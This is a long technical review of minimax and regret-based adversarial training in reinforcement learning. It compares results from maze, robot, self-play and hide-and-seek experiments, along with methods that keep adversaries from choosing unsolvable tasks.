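A robust-control engineer can accept all these proofs and still reject the objection. The minimax objective exists to guarantee performance, so if the uncertainty set includes a case that no controller can handle, a worst case of zero is the correct answer. If sealed goals can occur after deployment, the designer needs to know that no amount of training will let the agent reach them. If they can't, the designer should not have included them in the set, and a less hostile adversary would only have hidden that mistake.

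Designers often know enough to choose a sensible set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) uses a set of only three pole lengths for the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Robust agents did better than ordinary ones on unseen variations, even when the ordinary agents trained on far more samples with greater variety. A worst-case objective over a small set can therefore produce robustness that extra experience alone does not.

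Researchers in robust learning have also worked for years on how to choose the uncertainty set. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reviews ways to make policies less conservative, such as avoiding rectangular sets or putting a probability distribution over the set, and proposes learning the set during training. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) removes implausible models from the usual sets. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) adapts the shape of the set to the changes that most affect the agent's return.

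The reply refutes the objection that the minimax objective is defective because it chooses unsolvable levels. The remedy is easy to apply in the maze, where a path search can reject every layout with an unreachable goal before training starts.

Not every simulator allows such a test. Lanier and colleagues agree that a designer can tune the range of forces by hand when the only question is how hard to push a cart with a pole. Their harder example is a warehouse robot whose simulator includes unreachable items and a hallway that traffic blocks permanently. Writing rules that exclude every impossible combination may be impractical there, and too narrow a set of conditions leaves the robot unprepared for some it will meet. They point out that earlier work on adversarial reinforcement learning assumed a well-chosen set. Advising the designer to choose a better set is correct, but it leaves the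 designer with much of the problem that the adversary was meant to solve.

Even with a perfectly chosen set of environments, a minimax adversary does not teach. Suppose the 20-fork maze occurs in deployment and some policy can solve it. The maze belongs in the set, because a guarantee that excluded it would be of little use. But the adversary will give it to an untrained policy from the start, when the chance of success is one in a million. The policy needs shorter mazes first, and if the designer removes the long one from the set to provide them, the guarantee no longer covers it.

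## What happened when adversaries were free to build unsolvable tasks

Dennis and colleagues tested their objection in the maze by training the same kind of agent in three ways. Their own method, PAIRED, rewards the adversary with an estimate of regret, which is the return of a second learning agent (the antagonist) minus the protagonist's return. The minimax baseline has no antagonist, so the adversary gains only from the protagonist's failures. Domain randomization places the agent, the goal and the blocks at random.

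They trained each kind of agent five times from different random starts, then gave each trained agent 10 tries at mazes it had never seen. The two hardest were Labyrinth, a spiral, and Maze, where the agent has to back out of dead ends.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 tries, so the minimax agents' 10% is five successes, which may all have come from one training run. These agents still coped with the two easiest tests, which only changed the number of scattered blocks, although they did significantly worse than the other agents with 50 blocks. The mazes they solved during training had routes about as long as those in the mazes solved under randomization. They may have picked up these skills early, before the adversary learned to wall off the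 goal.

A population of three adversaries and three agents, paired at random for each episode, did no better on this measure. Extra adversaries had helped Vinitsky and colleagues' robots because each one could push in a different direction, but in the maze all the adversaries have the same best strategy.

### Tuning and the randomization baseline

Dennis and colleagues tuned both adversaries with the same search over network size, randomness, memory, the way of placing blocks and the time allowed to reach the goal. But for the tests on new mazes, they first shortlisted the settings that gave the adversary the highest reward, and only then compared agents on validation mazes. A minimax adversary gets a high reward when the protagonist fails, so the shortlist favoured the runs in which the protagonist did worst. This was a faithful test of the minimax objective, but choosing settings only to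 produce a good agent might have given better results with the minimax adversary.

The two methods also differed in how the agents were rewarded. In the runs behind the table, the PAIRED agents received the maze's ordinary reward and a small penalty at each step that depended on how well the other agent had done. Dennis and colleagues found that agents seemed to learn to solve more complex mazes when trained on the ordinary reward alone, but the best settings they found for new mazes included the penalty. PAIRED's lead may therefore have come partly from the penalty rather than entirely from the adversary's reward.

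The randomization baseline is a bigger problem. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues reran the comparison and pointed out that the random mazes of 2020 were limited to 25 blocks, while the adversaries could place 50. When both had 50, randomization beat PAIRED. After 500 million training steps, agents trained on random mazes solved nearly all the test mazes. The 0% in the table is therefore due more to the sparseness of the random mazes than to their randomness.

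This correction weakens the case for PAIRED, but it also makes the minimax adversary look worse. In 2020 the minimax adversary seemed roughly level with randomization, or slightly ahead. With a fairer baseline, it is far behind a method that needs no adversary.

### Later minimax baselines

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps, this time with 25 blocks for every method. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which introduced the ACCEL method, reported minimax results in three kinds of world. The table compares minimax with randomization and PAIRED. Where it gives a range for randomization, the experiment used two random generators.

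| Test | Measure | Minimax | Randomization | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mazes (2021) | Mean return | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Twelve mazes (2022) | Solved | 5% | 62% | 39% |
| Lava grid, no lava | Solved | 76% | 81–89% | 77% |
| Lava grid, 10 lava tiles | Solved | 5% | 12–33% | 12% |
| Lava grid, 20 lava tiles | Solved | 11% | 6–23% | 6% |
| Two-legged walker, basic course | Mean return | 154 | 262 | 207 |

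The two rows of maze results are not independent, because *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) took its minimax and PAIRED figures from Jiang and colleagues' work instead of training new agents. But the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. The minimax agents succeeded in at most 14% of tries on each of the twelve mazes, even simple ones such as four connected rooms, where agents trained on random mazes succeeded in 77%.

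The exception is the lava grid, where minimax did about as well as PAIRED and the weaker of the two random generators. The grid measures 7 by 7, the agent can see all of it, and touching lava ends the episode with no reward. Training lasted only about 20 million steps, against 250 million in the mazes, so the adversary may not have had time to get good at lowering the agent's reward. This would fit the earlier argument that a minimax adversary does the least harm while it is still unskilled, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

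Besides building unsolvable levels, a learned adversary can be a poor teacher because it places dozens of blocks before it gets any reward, and the agents it is trying to influence keep changing. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that PAIRED's adversary tended to settle too early on a narrow range of mazes. Rewarding the adversary and both agents for varied choices raised the average solve rate on twelve test mazes from 24% to 45%. Having the protagonist also imitate the antagonist raised it to 59%.

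So even an adversary with the right incentive can teach badly, and some of the minimax agents' failure may have the same mundane causes. These causes don't easily explain the gap between minimax and PAIRED, because both adversaries built their mazes in the same way and had the same difficulties. A minimax adversary that settles on one kind of sealed maze has also met its objective, so this isn't a fault in the training.

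In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the adversary could make a maze harder without sealing off the goal, by blindfolding the agent. The paper reports that here too, agents trained on minimax return solved fewer test mazes than agents trained with its own method.

Newer papers seem to have dropped minimax as a baseline. The maze results in *PACE* (2026) compare the new method with randomization and three methods that replay or edit selected levels, but not with minimax. The most informative recent test comes from a 2025 paper about a different problem.

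### When reward is not sparse

In all these mazes the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, but the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward as it goes along. Dennis and colleagues first trained it for 100 iterations without an adversary. They then let the adversary add torques to the robot's joints, with a limit that rose from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's own strength over 300 iterations.

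Once the adversary reached full strength, the minimax agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED agent faced an equally strong adversary, but that adversary earned nothing by defeating both the PAIRED agent and the second agent trained alongside it, and the task remained possible. When the researchers later varied the robot's mass and friction, the minimax agent did poorly and the PAIRED agent did better.

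In the maze, learning collapsed because a beginner never reached a success. The hopper had already had some practice, and its reward was not sparse, so its collapse had a different cause. A strong enough adversary can evidently also ruin an agent that has started to learn.

The task may have been unsolvable by then. Dennis and colleagues say that the full-strength adversary could make it so, and this is plausible. If the adversary's torques are added to the robot's, and the adversary pushes a joint one way with the robot's full strength, the robot can hold the joint still or move it further the same way, but can't drive it back. The adversary can do this without seeing the robot. But nobody searched for a policy that could survive those torques, and Donti and colleagues' experiments showed that adversarial training can also collapse when such a policy exists.

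The hopper test also provides little evidence about an adversary with a sensible limit. Dennis and colleagues concluded only that minimax training fails when nobody has tuned the limit carefully. Pinto and colleagues, who chose a limit, had already warned about very large forces.

The walker in the last row of the table is another case with frequent rewards. Its adversary shapes the terrain, with stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Minimax training gave an average return of 154 on the basic course, which is well above zero but about half of what the best methods scored (around 300). The ten runs varied widely, with a standard error of 59. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that most methods struggled on the harder courses because agents lose 100 points for falling, so an agent that meets too much impossible ground may learn to stay upright instead of walking.

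### Changing only the score

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal because it usually coincides with the right one. In their main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a 13-by-13 maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to run to that corner. They varied α, the share of training mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere, from 0 to 1.

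Their adversaries searched for mazes rather than learning to build them. One method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new random levels, tries the current agent on them and keeps those with the highest scores. In the others, it trains the agent on levels from the store. ACCEL works similarly but also makes small random changes to levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

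The score is normally estimated regret. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced it with the negative of the agent's latest average return in level replay and two variants of ACCEL, changing nothing else. This comparison is cleaner than the one from 2020 because there is no antagonist to remove. No network has to learn to build mazes either, so the difficulties that Mediratta and colleagues described can't explain the result.

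The stores quickly filled with levels on which the agent earned nothing. For most values of α, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, averaged over training, compared with about 18% of the random mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly whether the cheese was in the corner or elsewhere. They also failed in a second world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Goal misgeneralization was hardly an issue any more, because these agents weren't competent at pursuing any goal.

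The appendix also says that the share of unsolvable mazes falls "to around 50% for α=0". This must be a slip for α = 1, because the sentence describes what happens as α increases from 0. The training mazes at α = 0 are also almost identical to those at α = 0.00001, another tested value, so a jump from 50% to 80% between the two would make no sense. A lower figure does make sense at α = 1, where cheese in the middle of a maze is harder to cut off than cheese in a corner, and only about 7% of the random mazes are unsolvable. Going from 7% to 50% at α = 1 multiplies the odds of an unsolvable maze by about 13, and going from 18% to 80% at the low end multiplies them by about 18, so the adversary's bias toward unsolvable mazes was similarly strong at both ends.

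Random search must have found far more than 4,096 unsolvable mazes, but they did not fill the stores completely. This is because a solvable maze that the agent always fails gets the same top score of zero as a sealed one, so replacing it with a sealed one would not raise the score.

About a fifth of the mazes in the store were solvable. Training lasted 200 million steps, so if the method drew evenly from the store, about 40 million of them took place in solvable mazes. If these had been ordinary mazes, the agent would probably have learned at least a little from them. Agents trained on random mazes did well with the cheese in the corner even though 18% of those mazes were unsolvable. Sealed mazes wasted most of the training, but the agent probably failed completely because the solvable mazes were also hard. This agrees with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' hypothesis that the agent never received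 any reward.

### The return floor

The same appendix contains the theorem about minimax policies mentioned earlier. Let $b$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get on the levels the adversary chooses, which in the theorem are those where even an optimal policy does worst. For any other level $L$, the return floor is the smallest achievable return that is no lower than $b$:

$$c(L, b) = \min_{\pi} \{\, J(\pi, L) : J(\pi, L) \ge b \,\}$$

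By the theorem, there is a minimax policy whose expected return after deployment is the average of $c(L, b)$ over the deployment levels.

The proof constructs such a policy. The agent can see which level it is in, so it can behave differently in each. The policy plays as well as possible on the adversary's levels and earns exactly $c(L, b)$ on all the others, so its worst result is $b$. No policy can guarantee more than $b$ on the adversary's levels, so this one is optimal under the minimax rule.

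If some mazes are sealed, $b$ is zero, so a minimax policy only has to average at least zero in every other maze. Every policy does that, so all policies tie again. Suppose instead that every maze is solvable and that the longest route to the cheese takes 60 steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the best return in that maze is $0.999^{59}$, or about 0.94. Every minimax policy must then average at least 0.94 in every maze, which means finding the cheese at least 94% of the time.

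In this world, then, the theorem matters only because some mazes are unsolvable. In other environments, it could matter even if every level were solvable, provided the best achievable return varied a lot between levels. The theorem identifies which policies the objective permits but doesn't predict which one a learner will find. In the experiment, the agents ended up with policies close to the worst the objective allows.

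### Unsolvable or merely too hard

None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of unsolvable levels from that of very hard ones. The difference matters in practice because a filter that rejects sealed mazes removes only the unsolvable levels.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark with four-legged robots, gives some indirect evidence. Its main comparison has no minimax adversary, but it reports results separately for the test levels it counts as solvable. One robot, the Go1, succeeded on 3.9% of all test levels and 4.5% of the solvable ones after training on random terrain. Random training with an easier start raised these figures to 13.2% and 14.9%. Only about one test level in eight was unsolvable, so most failures happened on terrain that a better policy could have crossed. The improvement suggests that too much difficulty too soon can hold a learner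 back even when most levels have a solution.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had most of what they needed to settle the question for the maze. For other experiments in the same paper, they had written a graph search that computes the best achievable return in every maze. Using it to remove the sealed mazes and then rerunning the return-minimising adversaries would show how much of the failure remains. The worlds are small enough for this, since one training run in the cheese maze took about 80 minutes on a single graphics processor.

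## When a zero-sum opponent does teach

AlphaGo Zero became one of the strongest Go players in the world by playing against itself, so its opponent's reward was always the exact negative of its own. That opponent had no more incentive to guide learning than the maze adversary does, but AlphaGo Zero still learned very well by playing it. Dennis and colleagues were right about the incentive, but a learner can still improve if something else stops the opponent from becoming unbeatable.

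### Playing against a copy

In self-play, an agent trains against its own current or earlier versions. Go isn't quite symmetric, because one player moves first, but *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) makes such games symmetric by counting a pair of games, one from each side. Let $u(\pi, \nu)$ be the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against policy $\nu$, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the players changes the sign, so

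$$u(\pi, \nu) = -u(\nu, \pi), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad u(\pi, \pi) = 0$$

If there are no draws, an agent beats a copy of itself half the time. The bound on the training signal, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is then at its maximum, however strong the agent is.

Symmetry also rules out unsolvable opponents, because a learner can break even against any policy $\nu$ by playing $\nu$ itself. The rules of Go give both players the same moves, so neither can do anything like walling off the goal.

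A beginner might win only one game in a million against a perfect opponent, so it would still learn very little, as in the maze with 20 forks. In self-play, the first opponent knows as little as the learner. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses this to explain why AlphaGo Zero met easy problems before hard ones. The opponent doesn't have to match the learner's skill exactly. If it wins 90% of games, the signal bound is still 0.3, compared with the maximum of 0.5, but if it wins 99.9%, the bound falls to 0.03.

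Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tried this with simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. They called the result "a perfect curriculum", but the training needed help to get started. A humanoid that moves at random can't walk, let alone score a goal, so a kicker loses every time, even to an equally unskilled goalkeeper.

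They therefore added a reward at each step for behaviour such as standing and moving towards the ball, and phased it out over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. Agents that kept this reward throughout did worse. In sumo, they learned to stand up and walk to the centre of the ring, but lost to agents that had trained mostly on the reward for winning.

Some of the skill carried over to a task with no opponent. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo-trained humanoid to wind, which it had never encountered. Under the weakest force, it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. Under a force three times as strong, it lasted 123 steps and the walking agent lasted 95.

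### A robot that shakes and snatches

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained an adversary on a real two-armed robot. One arm learned to pick up objects using camera images. A force sensor in the gripper detects whether the arm is holding something, but it also registers weak grasps as successes. So after each successful grasp, an adversary tried to dislodge the object.

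The first adversary shook the arm at a fixed speed and size, choosing among 15 combinations of arm orientation and shaking direction. The second used the robot's other arm to grab the object and pull, choosing among 36 grips. Both learned from experience which move was most likely to work.

A failed grasp had a training target of 0. For a successful one, the target was

$$1 - \alpha \max_u D(u)$$

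where $D(u)$ is the adversary's estimate of the chance that move $u$ dislodges the object, and α sets how much this counts. (It has nothing to do with the α in the cheese mazes.) The adversary thus turned a crude yes-or-no label into a measure of how firm the grasp was. With α = 1 and an adversary that was sure to win every time, all the targets would be 0 and the network could not tell good grasps from bad.

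The adversary was much weaker than that, even though Pinto and colleagues cut the gripping force from 35 newtons to 7 to favour it. The grasping network had already learned from 40,000 attempts. Shaking dislodged about 500 of its 2,400 successful grasps, and snatching dislodged about 200 of 700.

They then tested the networks on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries at each and no adversary present. A try succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm.

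| Training | Weak grip | Full grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The network without an adversary had trained on 56,000 grasps, more than the others, so the amount of data doesn't explain its lower scores. But the gains were uneven. With a full grip and both adversaries, success rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 on a water gun and fell from 10 to 6 on a hand tool. Each overall figure comes from only 100 tries, so the difference between 80% and 82% could be chance. The network without an adversary also trained without any shaking, so random shakes might have worked as well as learned ones.

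### Opponents that rebuild the room

The grasping adversary could act only after the protagonist had succeeded at something. In the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), the opponents could rearrange the environment, which makes the game much more like the maze.

Hiders get a reward of 1 when all of them are out of sight and -1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. Agents can drag boxes and ramps around and lock them in place, but they get no direct reward for doing so. The seekers can't move during a preparation phase at the start of each game.

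Six stages of play emerged:

1. Seekers chased the hiders.
2. Hiders moved boxes to build shelters and locked them.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. Hiders put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, a trick known as box surfing.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes and ramps first.

The hiders always aimed to shut the seekers out, and a locked shelter is similar to a sealed goal. But the hiders began as incompetent as the seekers, and they had to build each shelter before time ran out, using whatever objects were available in a room whose layout changed. So for most of training the seekers had some way in, and whenever they found a new one, the hiders had something new to learn.

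Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the range of strategies was "inherently bounded" and would probably not go beyond the six stages. This is roughly what one would expect if the objection is right, since the seekers have no obvious reply once the hiders can lock everything in time. In a variant where the hiders also had food to protect, they learned to trap the seekers, which is even closer to walling off the goal.

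The agents needed a great deal of experience to get even this far. OpenAI's blog post *emergent tool use* reports that agents trained with the smaller batch sizes never reached the fourth stage in the time allowed. The skills also transferred only modestly to separate tests. Hide-and-seek agents did better on many tasks than agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring, but not dramatically better, and they didn't learn much faster.

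### A teacher that competes with its student

In Heterogeneous Adversarial Play (HAP), a 2025 method, the teacher picks tasks from a fixed list, and its reward is the negative of the student's return. The game is not symmetric, but in a small navigation test the adversary still behaved as a teacher should, choosing a task more often while the student failed it and less often once the student had mastered it.

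The best evidence that this helps comes from comparing students with the same learning algorithm. On the Minigrid tasks, that algorithm scored 0.367 on its own and 0.527 with the HAP teacher. HAP also beat a hand-made curriculum that ran from easy to hard, which scored 0.33. On two sets of tasks modelled on Minecraft, HAP led by 0.562 to 0.516 on CRAFT and by 0.723 to 0.697 on a version of Crafter without the need to survive. On the original Crafter, HAP scored 14.3%, about the same as DreamerV3, its closest rival on the easier version. The best published method in the paper's comparison scored 19.4%.

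*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* removed the safeguards one at a time, which helps show how much of this is due to the zero-sum reward. Without the bonus for spreading the teacher's choices, the overall Minigrid score fell to 0.467, below the best competing method's 0.493, and the score on hard tasks fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Without the minimum probability, the score on hard tasks was about the same, at 0.21, but the student apparently learned the easy tasks in only three runs out of ten and the middle ones in only one. Removing the initial practice without a teacher made little difference. The paper also reports that training sometimes collapsed because the teacher made pathological choices, which is why the method includes these safeguards.

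So the competitive reward directs practice towards the student's weaknesses, while the floor keeps the student practising everything else. Neither prevents the teacher from favouring an impossible task if the list contains one.

An appendix describes another reward rule, but it gives the teacher no reason to prefer useful tasks to impossible ones. The teacher gets zero, the highest reward available, whether the student's average score is zero or moderate, and loses points only when the student has nearly mastered the tasks. The training procedures printed in the paper use the plain negative return instead.

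A study with 30 people gives some further support. People who followed lessons chosen by HAP learned Minigrid about as fast as people who followed an expert-written tutorial, and both groups did better early on than people with no tutorial.

### Keeping the outcome in doubt

In each of these cases, something limited what the opponent could do, its skill stayed within reach of the learner's, both sides learned together, and the learner sometimes won and sometimes lost. The proof about vanishing gradients depends only on the last condition, and the others matter mainly because they help produce it.

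None of the other three conditions is enough by itself. The minimax maze adversary learns alongside its protagonist, but learning only helps it find mazes where the goal is sealed off. A perfect Go player has limited power because it obeys the same rules as a beginner, but the beginner never wins. The humanoid kicker and goalkeeper started out equally unskilled, but the kicker never scored.

Training two separate networks together doesn't keep them evenly matched, either. In Bansal and colleagues' race between two ants, one agent got ahead early and the other never recovered. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent and can't get ahead of it in this way. This is a large advantage, and an adversary with a different job, such as building mazes, doesn't have it.

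A learner that is told only whether it won or lost needs varied outcomes to learn, but it may not learn even with them, as in the example of the door that opens at random. Learners that get frequent rewards, such as the simulated walkers, can improve even while losing every contest.

### Going round in circles

Even training against a perfectly matched opponent can fail to improve an agent. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and always trains until it beats its latest version. It goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds of training the agent is no better than when it started.

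*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that treating a win over the last version as progress in self-play assumes the game is transitive. They say cycles are common in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker and StarCraft. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* suggests that most games have both transitive and cyclic structure, with the most cycles among middling players and few at the top.

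The usual precaution is to train against older versions as well. Bansal and colleagues compared four ways of choosing sumo opponents from an agent's own history. The table shows how often the resulting agents beat those trained in the other three ways. (The rows don't average 50% because of draws.)

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
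| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All of training | 35% | 50% |

Training against the opponent's latest version worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid. Training against very old versions helped the ant but not the humanoid, perhaps because an untrained humanoid falls over and its opponent learns nothing from winning.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found the opposite in a card game. Agents that trained against their current version won 43.5% of games against a rule-based player called Smart, compared with 40.6% for agents that trained against saved versions. They also did better against Smart than agents that had trained only against Smart. Shuffled cards may already provide the variety that wrestlers have to get from older opponents, though the experiment doesn't test this.

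*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a compromise that weights each old opponent by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's chance of beating it. An evenly matched opponent then comes up about 25 times as often as one the learner beats 99% of the time. An opponent the learner never beats gets zero weight, which avoids hopeless matches but also stops the learner from practising against an opponent that has found a reliable way to beat it.

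### Winning by a quirk

An opponent gets the same reward for winning whether or not the learner learns anything useful from it. Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a long time against one opponent adapted to its habits and did badly against others. Training three policies together and pairing them at random produced a clearly better humanoid wrestler, but made little difference to the ant wrestler.

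Opponents can also exploit the simulator. Box surfing works only because the physics of hide-and-seek lets an agent drag the box it is standing on. One of the six stages therefore depends on a quirk of the simulator, and the next stage is a defence against it. Hiders sometimes pushed the ramps through the walls and out of the play area, which left the seekers with no ramp to climb. The designers also had to penalise agents for straying too far, because hiders would otherwise occasionally run away with a box for the rest of the game.

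## Keeping the adversary within solvable tasks

Unlike a Go player, an adversary that controls the wind or the layout of a maze has no rules to keep it beatable, so the designer has to limit it. Several remedies still reward the adversary when the protagonist fails, but restrict what it can do or penalize extreme actions.

### Budgets and schedules

The simplest way to limit the adversary is to cap its strength at a fixed level throughout training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) tested this on simulated robots whose motors carry out a weighted average of two commands, $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon \bar{a}$, where $a$ comes from the protagonist and $\bar{a}$ from the adversary. Training with a strong adversary (ε = 0.2) clearly lowered performance under normal conditions on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but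 it helped most robots cope with changes in properties such as their mass. A weak adversary (ε = 0.01) left normal performance intact but added less robustness. Performance generally fell as ε rose from 0 to 0.2, but not steadily, so the designer has to train several times on each task to find a good value.

A fixed cap also doesn't adjust as the protagonist improves. A schedule that strengthens the adversary over time does not fully solve this, because the protagonist may not keep up. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a fixed probability of perturbing the robot with one that rises linearly and one that adapts to the policy's performance. The linear schedule hurt performance under normal conditions, because too much of the stored experience came from perturbed runs. The adaptive schedule reduced this loss and kept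 the robustness.

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a drone on increasingly distorted observations, keeping the errors in its value estimates at each stage similar to those of the previous stage. When they then fed the drone false satellite positions, an attack it had not been trained on, it completed 99 to 100% of its missions. The best of the other robust methods they tested completed 20 to 24%, fewer than a policy with no robust training. Because the design combines a schedule of increasing distortion with error matching, the schedule may not account for all of the improvement.

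An adaptive rule also needs a good measure of whether the adversary is too strong. Liu and colleagues' rule adjusts ε according to the distance between the two motor commands. The paper says the attack weakens when the commands are close together, but its printed formula makes the attack stronger in that case. Either way, we can't tell from the distance whether any policy could still succeed. The method did better than the same learner without an adversary when the robots' properties changed.

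### A bonus for restraint

In H∞ control, a penalty on disturbance energy restrains the adversary. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a bonus instead. They trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. The zero-sum version failed in three ways: the car drove too cautiously, never recovered from early failures in training, or learned to handle only full-strength disturbances because the adversary always used them.

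They therefore changed the adversary's reward to

$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$$

where $r_1$ is the protagonist's reward and $r_c$ pays 3 points per time step for each of the two disturbances that stays below its maximum. While the car drives badly anyway, strong and weak disturbances do about equal damage, so the adversary does best to collect the bonus. Once the car can cope with weak disturbances, stronger ones become worthwhile.

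The adversary gets the same bonus for a push at 1% of the maximum as for one at 99%, so the bonus discourages only the very strongest pushes. Because the adversary draws its pushes from a normal distribution, it has to center them somewhat below the limit to stay under it. The bonus also changes what the adversary gains from a crash, which may matter more. The car loses 5 points when it crashes, and the run ends. Without the bonus, an adversary facing a perfect driver loses 3.5 points per step, so it has reason to end the run. With both bonuses, it gains at least 2.5 points per step while the car stays on the road, so unless the run is nearly over, it does better by making the car drive poorly than by making it crash.

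The bonus alone wasn't enough. When Ma and colleagues changed the car's dynamics, most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in both safety and driving quality. The exception combined the bonus with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the other's average past behaviour. The car trained this way had no collisions under heavy-tailed disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. With changed dynamics, it was safer than the ordinary learner and drove only slightly worse.

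### An adversary that starts out random

Another way to weaken an adversary is to make it choose badly. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, introduced QARL, which controls the quality of the adversary's choices with a temperature τ. If $J(s,b)$ is the protagonist's expected return when the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$, the adversary picks $b$ with a probability proportional to

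$$e^{-J(s,b)/\tau}$$

Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 0 and another leaves it with 10. At a temperature of τ = 100, the adversary picks the more damaging push 52% of the time. This rises to 73% at τ = 10 and almost 100% at τ = 1. Training starts at a high temperature, where the adversary acts nearly at random, and gradually lowers it towards zero. Each reduction must keep the protagonist's average return above a floor that the designer sets.

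Reddi and colleagues compared methods on 15 simulated control tasks. They measured each finished policy's performance under a new adversary trained against it, and its robustness to changes in properties such as mass and friction with no adversary present. The table gives the change relative to the same learner trained without an adversary.

| Method | What limits the adversary | Performance | Robustness |
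|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Fixed cap on force | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| CAT | Cap that rises linearly | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | Cap that rises subject to a performance floor | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Temperature that falls subject to a performance floor | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both methods use the same kind of automatic schedule. Limiting how well the adversary chose its actions worked far better than limiting how hard it pushed. QARL's lead may be less general than it appears in the table, since it beat RARL on only two of four tasks in later tests by Wu and colleagues.

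Neither a falling temperature nor the floor excludes unsolvable levels. The bonus for spread-out choices in Heterogeneous Adversarial Play leads to the same formula. If the temperature fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the sealed goal's share of training would rise from 38% to 60%, and the average solve rate over all four levels would fall from 14% to 3%. A floor of 10% would stop the temperature somewhere between 0.5 and 0.1, but the protagonist would still spend more than a third of its training on a maze nobody can solve.

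### Weighing failure against what is possible

To avoid such mazes, the adversary needs to know what a better policy could have done. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, added this to its objective. For a weight η between 0 and 1, the adversary looks for the level $L$ that maximises

$$-\eta\, J(\pi, L) + (1-\eta) \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', L)$$

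The first term rewards the adversary when the protagonist fails, and the second rewards it for choosing solvable levels. A second agent estimates solvability by training on the adversary's current choice. Setting η = 1 gives the minimax adversary, while at η = 0 the adversary ignores the protagonist and picks the level with the highest achievable return.

Suppose the best achievable solve rates $q$ on the four levels are as follows. The last column shows which weights lead the adversary to each level.

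| Level | Solve rate $p$ | Best achievable $q$ | Weight η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.95 | Below 0.20 |
| Maze with a door | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.20 to 0.71 |
| Long maze | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | Above 0.80 |

The useful range was narrower in the experiments. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander against an adversary that delayed the lander's commands by up to 10 steps. Landers trained with a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, those trained with 0 were fragile, and those trained with 0.6 were already too cautious. A rule that adjusted the weight during training did about as well as the best fixed weights.

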